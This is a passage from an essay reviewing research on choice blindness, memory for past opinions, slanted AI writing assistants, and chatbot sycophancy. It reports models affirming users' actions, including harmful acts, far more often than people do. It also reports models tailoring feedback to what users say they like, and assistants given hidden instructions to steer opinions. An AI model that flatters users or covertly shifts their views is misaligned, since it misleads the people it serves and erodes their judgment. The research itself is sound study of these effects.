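In choice blindness experiments, people usually mistake something that isn't theirs for their own. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) reversed the trick by getting people to evaluate their own arguments while believing someone else had written them.

In the first experiment, 237 Americans solved five short logic problems online. In one problem, a shop sells apples among other fruit, and none of the apples are organic. Participants had to work out what follows about the fruit in the shop (some of it isn't organic). They picked one of five answers to each problem and wrote down their reasoning. They then saw each problem again, with a reminder of their own answer and another participant's answer and argument, and could change their answer.

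For the fourth problem, the reminder showed the participant an answer she hadn't given as if it were hers, and presented her real answer and argument as another person's. The substituted answer was the most common wrong one if she had been right the first time, and the right one if she had been wrong. She could keep the answer she had supposedly given or accept the argument she had written a few minutes earlier.

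The second experiment, with 174 people, added a first stage in which participants gave a quick, intuitive answer. Before the swap, they wrote an argument for that answer and could change it. This let Trouche and colleagues check how critical people were of their arguments while writing them.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Said afterwards that they had noticed the swap | 53% | 46% |
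| **Among the others:** rejected their own argument | 56% | 58% |
| Rejected it when it supported a wrong answer | 66% | 69% |
| Rejected it when it supported the right answer | 41% | 43% |

Participants who missed the swap rejected more than half of the arguments they had found good enough to write down. They rejected bad arguments more often than good ones, a distinction they had not made while writing. Writing an argument had mostly given them a justification for what they already thought. Across the whole group in the second experiment, participants abandoned 13% of their correct intuitive answers and 17% of their incorrect ones, a difference that could easily be chance.

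If people check a reason less carefully when they think it is their own, then forgetting its source can make them judge it less well, as well as credit the wrong party. The woman might have questioned the argument about skills if her brother had used it against her at dinner. Once she thinks of it as her own, she is likely to accept it without question, and she will be least able to tell a weak version from a strong one.

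But the experiments don't isolate the effect of ownership, because participants who thought the argument was a stranger's also thought it contradicted their own answer. Trouche and colleagues attribute the extra care mainly to disagreement, citing older findings that people are lenient with anyone's argument for a conclusion they already accept. If so, the woman would be lenient with the chatbot's argument even if she remembered where it came from, because it supports what she is inclined to do. The false reminder also gave participants who had answered wrongly a correct answer, and some may simply have seen that it was better. The extra severity also had a downside, since participants rejected over 40% of their own sound arguments.

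About half of the participants said they had noticed the swap and were excluded, so the rejection rates describe a selected group. In both experiments, people who had solved the problem correctly were more likely to say they had noticed (64% against 41%, and 61% against 30%). Those who remained had understood the problem less well, and people with a firmer grasp of their own argument might have treated it differently. However, Trouche and colleagues counted anyone who claimed to have noticed after being told about the swap, so that nobody who had spotted it would remain in the analysis. Only 32% of those people in the first experiment and 40% in the second could say which of the five problems had been affected, and guessing would give 20%.

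### Did people really fail to notice?

In most of these experiments, the evidence that people didn't notice a swap is that they said nothing about it, but some may have noticed and stayed silent. In *This is the person you selected* (Sauerland, 2014), pedestrians picked someone out of a photo lineup, and experimenters later presented a different person as their choice. At the time, 68.3% of the pedestrians said nothing, but when they answered a questionnaire afterwards, only 39.8% still appeared not to have noticed.

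Grassi and colleagues directly tested whether people notice a swapped choice without saying so. In their first experiment, 41 people chose the more beautiful of two color photographs on a computer 30 times. After eight of the choices, the computer displayed the rejected photograph for five seconds, and the experimenters asked participants why they had picked it. Participants objected to 56% of these swaps. The experimenters then revealed the trick, gave participants a sheet showing all the pairs, and asked which ones had been swapped. Participants correctly identified 83% of the swaps they had let pass, and they rarely selected pairs that hadn't been swapped.

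Of 13 people who had reported some swaps but not others, 11 said they hadn't objected to the rest because they thought they had pressed the wrong key. Of the ten who never objected, nine had assumed that the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Eight of those ten admitted giving reasons for choosing pictures they hadn't chosen. If they knew while they were talking that they hadn't chosen those pictures, their explanations were insincere and so weren't confabulation.

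People's pupils widen when they are surprised. Participants' pupils widened more at swapped photographs than at the ones they had chosen, whether or not they objected to the swap. Grassi and colleagues conclude that people often notice the swap but don't say so, and they doubt that choice blindness is a general feature of the mind.

Their second experiment supports this less strongly. It used black-and-white photographs of women's faces, like the original study, with 23 participants. Participants objected to 60% of the swaps, but later identified only 29% of those they had let pass. About a quarter of all swaps went both unreported and unidentified, yet participants' pupils widened even at these. Grassi and colleagues take a wider pupil as a sign of noticing, but it might also reflect a mismatch that never reached awareness, and there is no way to tell which from the pupil data. Combining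 the experiments, they estimate that participants had noticed about 65% of the swaps they didn't report. Most of these noticed but unreported swaps come from the color photographs (115, against 20 for the faces). Grassi and colleagues acknowledge that a person who identifies a swap afterwards may be working it out in hindsight.

People's willingness to object also depends on whom they trust. In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues interrupted a face-choice task with a fake Windows error message. An actor posing as a researcher came in to fix it and acted either confident or incompetent. At the next swap, 44% of participants who had met the incompetent researcher clicked a button to report that they had chosen the other face, compared with 11% of those who had met the confident one and 13% of those who had seen no error.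 Four trials later, the difference was too small to rule out chance.

In a second experiment, an actor in the waiting room posed as another participant and either praised or disparaged the laboratory. At the first swap, 25% of those who had heard it disparaged objected and none of the others did, but again the gap soon closed. A third experiment, with 442 people online, found a similar but smaller difference. In the second and third experiments, distrust also made people slightly more likely to object when nobody had swapped anything, so it didn't simply make them better at noticing swaps. Marchant and colleagues suggest that a swap produces a faint sense of error, which people attribute either to the experimenter or to themselves, and that they blame themselves when the experimenter seems competent.

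A less dramatic explanation of choice blindness is that a person who only weakly remembers her choice trusts a record that contradicts it. This may be reasonable, since records are usually right, but she still ends up accepting a choice she never made. The same reasoning could lead a user to defer to a chatbot's confident restatement of her opinion.

People can also do much better with help. Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the face experiment, but after some choices an expert interviewer helped participants describe how they had chosen. With this help, participants detected 80% of the swaps. Without it, they detected 33%, according to Marchant and colleagues. Petitmengin and colleagues conclude that people are usually unaware of how they decide, as Nisbett and Wilson said, but can become aware through particular mental acts that an interviewer can guide. The result is impressive but doesn't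 quite establish that conclusion. Participants only need to remember the face to catch a swap, and talking about the choice at length may have helped them do that, even if they were wrong about what attracted them to it.

People who miss a swap may still have had reasons for their original choice and been aware of them when they made it. Mouratidou, in *Choice awareness and manipulation blindness*, therefore proposes calling the effect *manipulation blindness*, because people fail to notice the swap.

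### How much people know about their choices

Choice blindness experiments show that people can mistake a substitute for their own choice or opinion. The criticism that some participants merely kept quiet out of politeness lowers the estimate of how often this happens, but it doesn't explain every case, because politeness would have given them no reason to hold a different political opinion a week later. Even so, recent measurements suggest that people often know their reasons quite well.

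Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, asked Americans to make 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent. The homes differed in nine respects, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Participants then reported how much weight they had given to each. The researchers fitted models to the choices to estimate the weights people had actually used, then correlated these with the reported weights for each person. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation. The average was 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in another. In a third study, with choices between real films, it was 0.57.

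About half of the people choosing homes had relied on a single feature, which is easy to report. But the correlations were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52 when such participants were excluded. People were worse at saying how they had combined the features, such as whether they had weighed everything or used a shortcut. Between 35% and 47% described their method correctly, compared with about 17% expected from guessing. Before the results were known, 147 decision researchers estimated the average correlation for the homes at 0.44, and only three guessed as high as 0.80.

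Perhaps participants had inferred their weights from the choices they remembered making, as Nisbett and Wilson or Carruthers would expect. To test this, Morris and colleagues showed other people the same choices and paid them to infer the weights accurately. These observers did fairly well, but their average correlations were lower than the participants' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. The participants therefore knew something that the observers couldn't infer. This is the comparison between self-knowledge and knowledge of others that Carruthers's critic asked for, at least for one kind of decision. The result doesn't refute Carruthers, who can reply that the observers never heard the participants' inner speech.

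Morris and colleagues tested people's insight into their own choices under favorable conditions. They told participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, gave them a hundred similar choices, and listed the nine features for them. Participants' accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and those who considered themselves insightful were no more accurate than the rest.

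These findings conflict less with the stockings study than they first appear to. Morris and colleagues asked about features that participants were deliberately weighing, whereas no shopper would have given the position of the stockings as a reason. The argument about outdated skills is like the size of a kitchen, and the woman may be able to say quite accurately how much it influenced her. The word "brave" is more like the position of the stockings. It isn't a feature of the plan, so she is unlikely to mention it, and if her friend suggested that it had made the difference, she would probably say no.

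## Do people notice when a writing assistant moves their opinion?

Someone who can't say what convinced her might still notice that her opinion has changed, but only if she remembers what she thought before. People tend to misremember their earlier opinions as closer to their current ones, which hides the change.

### Remembering an earlier opinion

In 1970, Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell asked students how much control students should have over the courses their university offered. A week later, the students wrote essays arguing for less control than they wanted. Those who felt they had freely chosen to write the essay moved toward its position, as in the tuition experiments that Carruthers discusses. They misremembered the answers they had given the week before and thought they had held their new opinions all along.

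In 1973, George Goethals and Richard Reckman had high school students discuss busing as a way to integrate schools. Each group consisted of students who agreed with one another, plus a confederate of the experimenters who argued the opposite case. The students' opinions moved toward the confederate's, and they then recalled their original opinions as closer to their new ones than to what they had written. They made this mistake even though the experimenters had said they would check the answers against the original questionnaires. Students who hadn't taken part in a discussion remembered their opinions well, so forgetting alone doesn't explain the mistake.

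Wolfe and Williams (2018), in *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*, measured how much people fail to notice changes in their own beliefs. Early in the semester, psychology students rated on a nine-point scale whether spanking is an effective way to discipline a child. Wolfe and Williams invited only students with fairly strong views for or against. About two months later, these students read about 1,900 words of evidence for one side. They then rated the claim again, handed in the sheet, and tried to circle the number they had chosen at the start of the semester. The first experiment had 128 students and the second had 117. In the table, 1 is the most extreme form of a student's original view and 5 means unsure.

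| Text the student read | Original rating | Rating after reading | Remembered original rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against her view, first experiment | 2.23 | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Against her view, second experiment | 2.18 | 3.92 | 3.48 |
| For her view, first experiment | 2.06 | 2.48 | 2.48 |
| For her view, second experiment | 2.33 | 2.65 | 2.75 |

In the first row, students moved 1.79 points on average, but they remembered starting only 0.44 points from where they ended up. The second row is nearly the same. If these students had estimated their change by comparing their current view with the one they remembered, they would have detected about a quarter of the actual change.

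Suppose the woman with the job went from 50% sure to 95% sure in an evening, and her memory was off by the same proportion. She would remember having been about 84% sure beforehand, so she would think the chatbot had raised her confidence by 11 points when the real increase was 45. Thinking harder wouldn't help, because the error is in her memory of how sure she was at the start.

Some of the error in the table has nothing to do with persuasion. Students who read a text supporting their own view also remembered a rating about 0.4 points too moderate, as expected of people selected for extreme answers. The error was about 0.9 points larger among students who read the opposing text, and this difference better measures how far a change of mind distorts memory. Students who remembered the text better were no more accurate about their old opinions.

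Wolfe and Williams suggest that people's current view comes to mind more easily than their old one, or that people assume their opinions are stable and infer their old view from their current one. They add that some students may have had no settled opinion before the first questionnaire and formed one while answering it. Those students would have had little to remember, as would someone who was only half inclined to resign.

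### Assistants that argue for one side

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues tested whether software that finishes people's sentences can change their opinions. They asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The others had an assistant, based on the early large language model GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made its suggestions favor either the view that social media is good or the view that it is bad. Writers could accept a suggestion word by word, ask for another, or keep typing.

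Independent judges found that people who wrote with an assistant were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue the assistant's side. In a later survey, 45% of those who had used an assistant favorable to social media said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The favorable assistant moved opinions by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one by 0.19. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely themselves and took only 11.5% whole from the assistant, so they weren't simply accepting text to finish sooner.

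*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) extended this work in two experiments with 2,582 people. Both were preregistered, meaning the researchers recorded their plans before collecting data so that they couldn't adjust the analysis to suit the results. People who wrote with a slanted assistant again ended up closer to its position, and a majority noticed neither the slant nor its influence on them.

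The news report *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in education. One group had an assistant that suggested phrases of about 24 words in favor of testing, a second read a list of the AI's arguments before writing without an assistant, and a third wrote with no help. The assistant moved opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale compared with writing with no help, and by more than the list did.

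In the second experiment, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of felonies, genetically modified organisms, or fracking. The researchers had asked for their opinions weeks earlier, so they could measure any change without relying on people's memories. The opinions of people who wrote with the assistant moved toward its side, while the opinions of those who wrote unaided did not change.

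Williams-Ceci and colleagues also warned some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote and others right after. Neither warning reduced the shift in their opinions. The researchers had expected the warnings to work because similar ones help people resist misinformation and because most people in the first experiment had missed the bias.

The later warning's failure is easier to explain. To correct for the assistant's influence afterwards, a person has to know how far her opinion has moved, but her memory of where it started has probably moved too. The earlier warning should have had a better chance of working because people could discount suggestions as they appeared. But a general warning doesn't identify which suggestions are misleading, and most were probably one-sided rather than false. A person can know that an assistant is biased toward testing and still think its point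 about testing is good. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that warnings might have to appear alongside the suggestions to work.

The experiments measured only short-term effects, so they don't show whether the new opinions last for weeks or wear off by the next day.

### Missing the slant, missing the change, denying the influence

Accounts of these experiments often say that people were "unaware" of the assistant's influence. That can mean they didn't notice that the suggestions were slanted, didn't notice that their own opinion had changed, or denied that the assistant had contributed to the change. A person can make any one of these mistakes without making the others.

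People often don't notice a writing assistant's slant, especially if they share it. In a study by Jakesch and colleagues, raters judged that 86% of the assistant's full-sentence suggestions supported the intended view. Yet only 10% of participants who agreed with the assistant denied that its suggestions were "balanced and reasonable". Among those who disagreed with it, 30% denied this, but more than half still called the suggestions balanced and reasonable. The question is a somewhat imperfect test of whether people noticed the slant, because a suggestion can be both one-sided and reasonable.

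As with flattery, recognizing the slant and resisting it are separate matters, and the failed warnings suggest that knowing about it is not enough.

Studies of memory for past opinions would predict that people miss the change, but Jakesch and colleagues didn't ask participants directly whether their opinion had changed. They did ask at the end what participants had believed before the task, to work out whom the assistant agreed with. The assistants had shifted these answers too, by 0.14 standard deviations, which is roughly two-thirds of the shift in current opinions if the two figures are comparable. This fits the pattern that Wolfe and Williams found. It also means that the assistant may have changed the minds of some people who seemed to have agreed with it all along.

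Denials of influence are the hardest of the three to interpret because, as with the shoppers and their stockings, they can be correct. About 34% of people whose view the assistant supported said it had "inspired or changed" their thinking and argument, compared with about 20% of those whose view it contradicted. Many of the denials may have been true, so these low figures aren't clear evidence that people missed the influence. The favorable assistant raised the share of people who called social media good by only ten percentage points, which could have happened if it had changed one answer in ten.

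For *Reactive Writers* (2026), Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues interviewed 19 people who had just written about social media with a slanted assistant, showing them a replay of the session. One writer saw the slant immediately, found it annoying, and argued against it. Another noticed drifting from a neutral position but was "fine with it" because they could always take the text back. A third said the assistant had no influence on them, because they had turned down some of its suggestions.

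That last argument is weak because the writers couldn't choose which suggestions appeared, even though they could reject any of them. Even the writer who disagreed with the assistant ended up arguing about the points it had raised.

Some writers recognized the influence only with help. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". While going over a replay of the session, this writer acknowledged that the assistant had steered the essay toward fake news, mental health and harassment. The replay may have helped by giving writers something more reliable than memory to consult, as the expert interviewer did for people who caught swapped photographs. It may also have led them to think that their interviewer was looking for influence.

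### Why asking about influence tells us little

To answer the question "Did the assistant influence you?" properly, a person would have to compare her current opinion with the one she would have now if she had written without the assistant. That is harder than remembering her old opinion, because an hour of unaided writing might also have changed her mind.

When asked how something changed their opinion, people often seem to report their current opinion instead. Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, found this with survey questions such as whether a scandal makes someone less likely to vote for a politician. A lifelong opponent may say yes, although she would never have voted for him anyway. People exaggerated the change much less when the researchers let them state their current opinion first.

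This could explain an odd pattern in Jakesch and colleagues' results, where people were more likely to say the assistant had influenced them if it already agreed with them. Some may have meant that they liked its arguments. But this group also accepted more of its suggestions, so they may have been right that it affected what they wrote. The question allows for both, since it asks whether the assistant inspired *or* changed their thinking *and* argument. Someone who had only borrowed a phrase could truthfully agree, as could someone who had reversed her position.

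Self-reports can be wrong in either direction. In the co-writing experiments, people seem to have reported too little influence, while Graham and Coppock's respondents reported too much. Similarly, Wolfe and Williams mention that people who read arguments on both sides of a controversy often say their views have become more extreme, although ratings taken before and after generally don't show it.

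Graham and Coppock recommend asking people what their attitude would have been if they hadn't known the information. According to *Errata On Graham and Coppock (2021)*, people get the direction of an effect wrong far less often with this question than with the usual one. This question would probably work better here too, because it keeps the woman from answering a different one. But it can't correct her memory of her original view. If she now believes she was nearly certain before she opened the chatbot, she will also believe she would have been nearly certain without it.

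A randomized comparison with people who wrote unaided avoids the problem, but it measures only the average effect across writers. Someone who wants to know whether the assistant changed her own opinion would do better to write that opinion down before she starts.

### Writing a view or having it in mind

Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments weren't designed to identify why finishing people's sentences changes their beliefs, but mentioned several possibilities. Most are forms of *self-persuasion*, in which people come to believe a view because they have written it. A writer who has argued for something she doubts may change her opinion to relieve the discomfort, which psychologists call cognitive dissonance. Or she may have no firm opinion and infer one from her own text, as a reader would. This second explanation is Bem's self-perception theory, and it resembles Carruthers's view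 that people know their beliefs by interpreting themselves.

The other explanation is that the suggestions make some considerations easier to recall. A writer who has just read several sentences about loneliness and bullying will probably think of them when asked in a survey whether social media is good for society. She may fairly weigh everything she remembers and still reach a slanted conclusion, because she doesn't recall the rest. On this account, the considerations she has in mind influence her opinion more than what she wrote does.

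There is some evidence for both accounts. The self-persuasion account fits the choice blindness experiments in which people's opinions moved further if they had to give reasons for the altered answers. Bhat and colleagues' interviews fit the other account. Several writers said they had barely started thinking when a suggestion appeared, and that judging it took less effort than coming up with something themselves. One said they wouldn't have thought of misinformation and hate speech without the suggestion.

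Bhat and colleagues also analyzed 1,291 writing sessions from the 2023 experiment. Writers with the critical assistant devoted more of their text to addiction, bullying and loneliness, and those with the favorable one wrote more about connecting with people around the world. The link between the topics suggested and the topics written about remained after the researchers accounted for text that writers had accepted directly. Part of that link must come from the writers' influence on the suggestions, since an assistant that continues a person's text tends to suggest what they are already writing about. But the experiment assigned the assistants at random, so the difference between the two groups is good evidence that the suggestions influenced the writers.

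Reading the arguments in a static list moved people's opinions less than receiving suggestions from the assistant while writing. If the assistant worked only by giving people new information or arguments, the list should have had about the same effect, so something about receiving suggestions while writing adds to their influence. Williams-Ceci and colleagues conclude that part of the effect comes from people incorporating biased viewpoints into their own writing.

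That conclusion is plausible, but the comparison doesn't separate self-persuasion from easier recall. The list came before the essay, whereas the suggestions appeared throughout the writing and continued the writer's own sentences, so they were both easier to write down and harder to forget. Reading alone can also change opinions. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, a 2025 experiment, people who only saw a slanted AI summary above their search results moved toward its position on publicly debated issues.

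People who never accept a suggestion provide a more useful test, because they haven't put the assistant's words in their essays. About 30% of participants in the first of the 2026 experiments accepted none, and Dolan reports that the shift occurred even among them. Williams-Ceci told Dolan, more cautiously, that attitudes shifted "even including" these people, which could just mean that the average shift remained when they were counted. If this group's attitudes did shift, copying the assistant's words can't fully explain the shift. They might still have persuaded themselves by putting the assistant's points in their own words.

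An experiment could distinguish the two explanations by having people write an essay for one side while the assistant keeps suggesting points for the other. Their opinions should move toward the essay's side if writing is what persuades them, and toward the assistant's side if recall matters more. The two versions of self-persuasion would be harder to distinguish. Greenwald (1975) discusses a proposal to test them by reminding people of their original opinion. The reminder should increase the change if people are relieving discomfort, because it makes the conflict more obvious, but reduce it if they are inferring their opinion from their behavior, because it gives them better evidence. Greenwald doubted that such tests could be decisive, since a defender of either theory could find a way to predict either result.

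Both explanations are worrying for the woman with the job. She typed out her reasons for leaving, and the chatbot kept adding to them. In the AI Memory Gap study, when people wrote up a chatbot's ideas themselves, they claimed most of those ideas as their own. She may similarly lose track of which points she started with.

### A slanted assistant is not an agreeable one

These assistants' suggestions supported the same side whatever the writer thought, so they were not generated to please under the counterfactual definition in the opening section. The experiments show that software can move people's opinions without their noticing, but they are only indirect evidence about software that moves people further in the direction they already lean.

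Jakesch and colleagues had to prevent the assistant from going along with people. In early trials, their instruction to favor one side worked until a writer argued strongly for the other, and then the model switched to the writer's side. They fixed this by inserting a second hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. Without it, someone who began by attacking social media would have received more and more help attacking it.

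The closest evidence on whether people would notice that kind of help comes from writers who happened to share the assistant's view. They were the least likely to see anything wrong with its suggestions, while writers who disagreed with it had a reason to be suspicious. In Bhat and colleagues' interviews, the three writers who found the assistant intrusive disliked its opinions, its style or its lack of originality. Writers who kept agreeing with it came to trust it more. One of them read each suggestion in full for about four sentences, then began pressing Tab without reading to the end.

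## Can people tell agreement that is deserved from agreement meant to please?

Writers who already shared the assistant's view had little reason to ask why it agreed with them. People flattered by other people are in much the same position. Around 100 CE, the Greek essayist Plutarch advised them in *How to Tell a Flatterer from a Friend*, which includes a test that also works on chatbots.

### Flattery between people

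Plutarch thought self-love makes people vulnerable to flatterers, because people are their own greatest flatterers and welcome an outsider who confirms what they would like to believe. He thought the dangerous flatterer behaves like a friend, shares one's tastes, and even offers frank criticism, though only of faults that don't matter. He worried less about the hanger-on who praises everything in the hope of a dinner.

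Plutarch had no use for a friend who copied his nods, since his shadow did that better. His test for a flatterer is to change your own view and watch whether the supposed friend follows. If you complain about an acquaintance, the flatterer says he never liked the man. If you later praise the same acquaintance, the flatterer is delighted and says he trusts him too. If you say you are giving up politics for a quiet life, he says you should have escaped the quarrels long ago. If you then say you have decided to stay in politics, he says a quiet life is pleasant but inglorious.

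The politics example closely resembles the woman's decision about her job, and the test applies the counterfactual definition from the opening section. But people run such a test only if they are already suspicious, and praise rarely makes them suspicious.

Roos Vonk's *Self-Serving Interpretations of Flattery* (2002) supports Plutarch's diagnosis. In three experiments, people who were flattered judged the flatterer more favorably than people who watched. Vonk's results pointed to vanity as the reason, rather than recipients being too busy with the conversation to think about motives. Most people think well of themselves and want to keep doing so, which makes a compliment seem accurate, while an observer has nothing to gain from believing it. If this carries over to chatbots, the woman's friend could read the transcript and judge the word "brave" better than she can.

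People who see through flattery may still respond to it. In *Insincere Flattery Actually Works* (2010), Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta had students read an advertisement in which a store complimented them on their taste in clothes. The store plainly wanted their money and couldn't have known how they dressed. Students who had time to think discounted the compliment, but their more favorable first reaction persisted and influenced their later behavior more than their considered one did. The two reactions differed less when the researchers reduced the students' need to feel good about themselves.

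B. J. Fogg and Clifford Nass tested how people respond to praise from a computer in *Silicon Sycophants* (1997). Their 41 participants worked on a task with a computer that commented on their contributions. One group believed the praise was sincere, a second knew that it had nothing to do with their work, and a third received neutral comments. People who knew the praise was empty still felt better, thought they had done better and liked the computer more than the third group did. They reacted much like the people who believed the praise was sincere, but with about 14 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference between the two.

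### How often chatbots side with the user

Telling the two kinds of agreement apart matters because chatbots seem to give the undeserved kind often. In the version of their study published in *Science* in March 2026, Cheng and colleagues report that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Between March and August 2025, they tested four commercial models (GPT-5, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and seven models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen that anyone can download.

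The 49% summarizes three tests:

- On 3,027 requests for personal advice, human advisers endorsed what the person had done or planned to do 39% of the time. The models' rate was 48% higher.
- On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and where voters had decided that they were, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.
- On 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed the act 47% of the time.

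The headline figure seems to be the average of 48, 51 and 47, which would make it a gap in percentage points. If so, the models endorsed about 87% of the advice seekers' actions, more than twice the human rate.

These rates leave out replies that took no explicit side, and the typical model took a side on only 885 of the 3,027 advice questions. In the Reddit test, Cheng and colleagues made each model choose between two verdicts. A model that picked at random would have sided with the poster half the time, so the 51% rate shows that the models judged these cases badly but doesn't show that they favored the user.

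A better test, and one closer to Plutarch's, is to describe the same quarrel from each side and see whether the model clears both parties. According to *When the market asks no price*, models tested on ELEPHANT, a benchmark for social sycophancy, affirmed both sides in 48% of cases. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, ran a similar test on a newer model, GPT-5.4-mini. Without special instructions, it told both parties that they weren't at fault in about 25% of 1,591 pairs. Some quarrels are nobody's fault, so a few of these verdicts may be right. The lower rate is only weak evidence that newer models are less sycophantic, because it comes from one small model.

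The same model did poorly on other tests. When a user mentioned holding a view, GPT-5.4-mini picked the answer that matched it 72 to 80% of the time. A neutral model would average 50%, since there were only two options. Naveed and Fain also asked it for feedback on arguments, poems and mathematical work, with and without a remark from the user. Excluding ties, the feedback was more positive in 95% of comparisons when the user added "I really like" the work, and in 2% when the user added "I really dislike" it. The model would have failed Plutarch's test almost every time, because the work itself hadn't changed.

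### What approval does to people who may be in the wrong

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans to see how this kind of approval affects people. In the first two, 1,605 participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels from the Reddit forum. Voters had found the writer at fault each time, but GPT-4o had not. Participants read a reply that either took the writer's side or said the writer was in the wrong. In the third, 800 people recalled a real quarrel they had had and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The model had hidden instructions to treat the participant's behavior either as reasonable and justified or as unreasonable and morally unacceptable.

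In the live conversations, people whose chatbot approved of them felt 25% more in the right than people whose chatbot disapproved, or about one point on a seven-point scale. They were also 10% less willing to apologize, make amends or change their behavior. The effects were larger for imagined quarrels, at 62% and 43% for feeling in the right and 28% and 21% for willingness to repair the relationship. Participants also wrote to the other person in the quarrel, and 75% of those whose chatbot disapproved apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those whose chatbot approved.

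Participants also trusted the approving model 6 to 9% more and were 13% more willing to use it again. In the imagined quarrels, people who trusted the model more were trusting a reply that voters thought was wrong.

Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral group because, they explain, people often read "neutral" replies as mild approval. Without one, we can't tell how much of the difference came from approval raising people's conviction and how much from disapproval lowering it. For the real quarrels, the researchers chose situations where fault was unclear and heard only one side, so some of the 800 people may have deserved the approval they got.

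Two changes that might have helped people discount the approval made no detectable difference to how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends. In one experiment, half of the replies sounded like a close friend and half like a machine. In another, researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI system had. When people thought the reply came from AI, they trusted it less and rated its quality lower, but it influenced them just as much.

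Political opinions respond in a similar way. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) had 3,285 people hold short conversations with chatbots in three experiments. Hedrih (2026) describes the designs in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans talked to GPT-4o. The researchers told it to validate some people's views on gun control and challenge other people's. A third group talked to it without these instructions, and a fourth talked to it about owning cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and health care. The third used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini.

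*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the validating chatbot made people's attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and their certainty 4.04 points higher, while the challenging one made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme. These shifts are small, but they followed one brief conversation about issues on which many Americans already had firm opinions.

The third experiment also separated validation from information by having some agreeing chatbots give facts that supported the user's view while others only expressed agreement. Attitudes became more extreme mainly because of the one-sided facts, while people's enjoyment came from the validation. For the woman with the job, this suggests that the two reasons the chatbot added did more to convince her than the word "brave", although the word may have kept her in the conversation. But she was deciding about her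 own life, and in Cheng and colleagues' experiments the chatbot mostly offered a judgment about the person's own behavior.

An ordinary chatbot may have weaker effects than one instructed to agree. In Rathje and colleagues' first experiment, GPT-4o without instructions did not make people's views significantly more extreme, which the researchers had not expected. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), a default chatbot was measurably sycophantic, yet after talking to it, people who had begun with opposite leanings gave slightly more similar estimates of what others would choose (by 0.11 standard deviations). They seem to have learned something from it, or at least believed they had. But in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), a default chatbot inflated people's confidence about as much as one instructed to be sycophantic. The effect of a chatbot's default behavior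 probably depends on the model and the task.

### Agreement that looks like fairness

None of these effects shows whether people recognized the flattery. To find that out, researchers have to ask them what they thought of the chatbot.

People can usually tell whether a chatbot agreed with them. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), most participants correctly said whether the chatbot had mostly agreed or disagreed with their views. They were less accurate when it disagreed, perhaps because it did so respectfully. If people can mistake polite disagreement for agreement, some may wrongly think a good adviser agrees with them.

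People are much worse at judging why the chatbot agreed. Rathje and colleagues found that participants saw the chatbot that validated them as unbiased and the one that challenged them as highly biased. The two had mirror-image instructions, so neither was neutral. As with the writing assistants, people noticed a slant when it went against them and missed it when it favored them. A fairly innocent explanation is that people who think their own view is right will also think a chatbot is right to share it, so earned agreement and flattery look the same to them.

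Cheng and colleagues may overstate the case when they report that participants often described the approving chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest". In their exploratory analysis of the reflections that people wrote after their conversations, 7% of those who had used the approving model and 8% of those who had used the disapproving one called it objective or unbiased, a difference small enough to be chance. Nobody had asked participants about objectivity, so the rest may have had any opinion or none. The disapproving model was no more objective than the approving one, since it was instructed to condemn whatever people had done. The result therefore shows that a few people in each group mistook a fixed verdict for an impartial one. It doesn't show how they would have described a model that really weighed their case.

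This mistake can be harmful. In the experiment that told participants the reply came from either a person or an AI, approval had a stronger effect on those who saw the adviser as more objective.

Sun and Wang (2026), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, came closer to asking people whether they could recognize flattery. They had 224 Americans discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot running GPT-4o, which began with a balanced overview and asked for the person's opinion. It then took the side of half the participants and kept giving the rest both pros and cons. Within each half, it praised some people warmly and stayed neutral in tone with others. Participants then rated how far they agreed that the chatbot seemed artificial, insincere, or to be "pretending something just to please its users". In the table, scores run from 1 to 7, and higher scores mean that the chatbot seemed more authentic.

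| Tone | Took the user's side | Kept giving both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Agreeing with people made the chatbot seem less authentic when it also complimented them, but more authentic when its tone was neutral. So with a neutral tone, people were, on average, more inclined to suspect the chatbot that treated both sides evenly.

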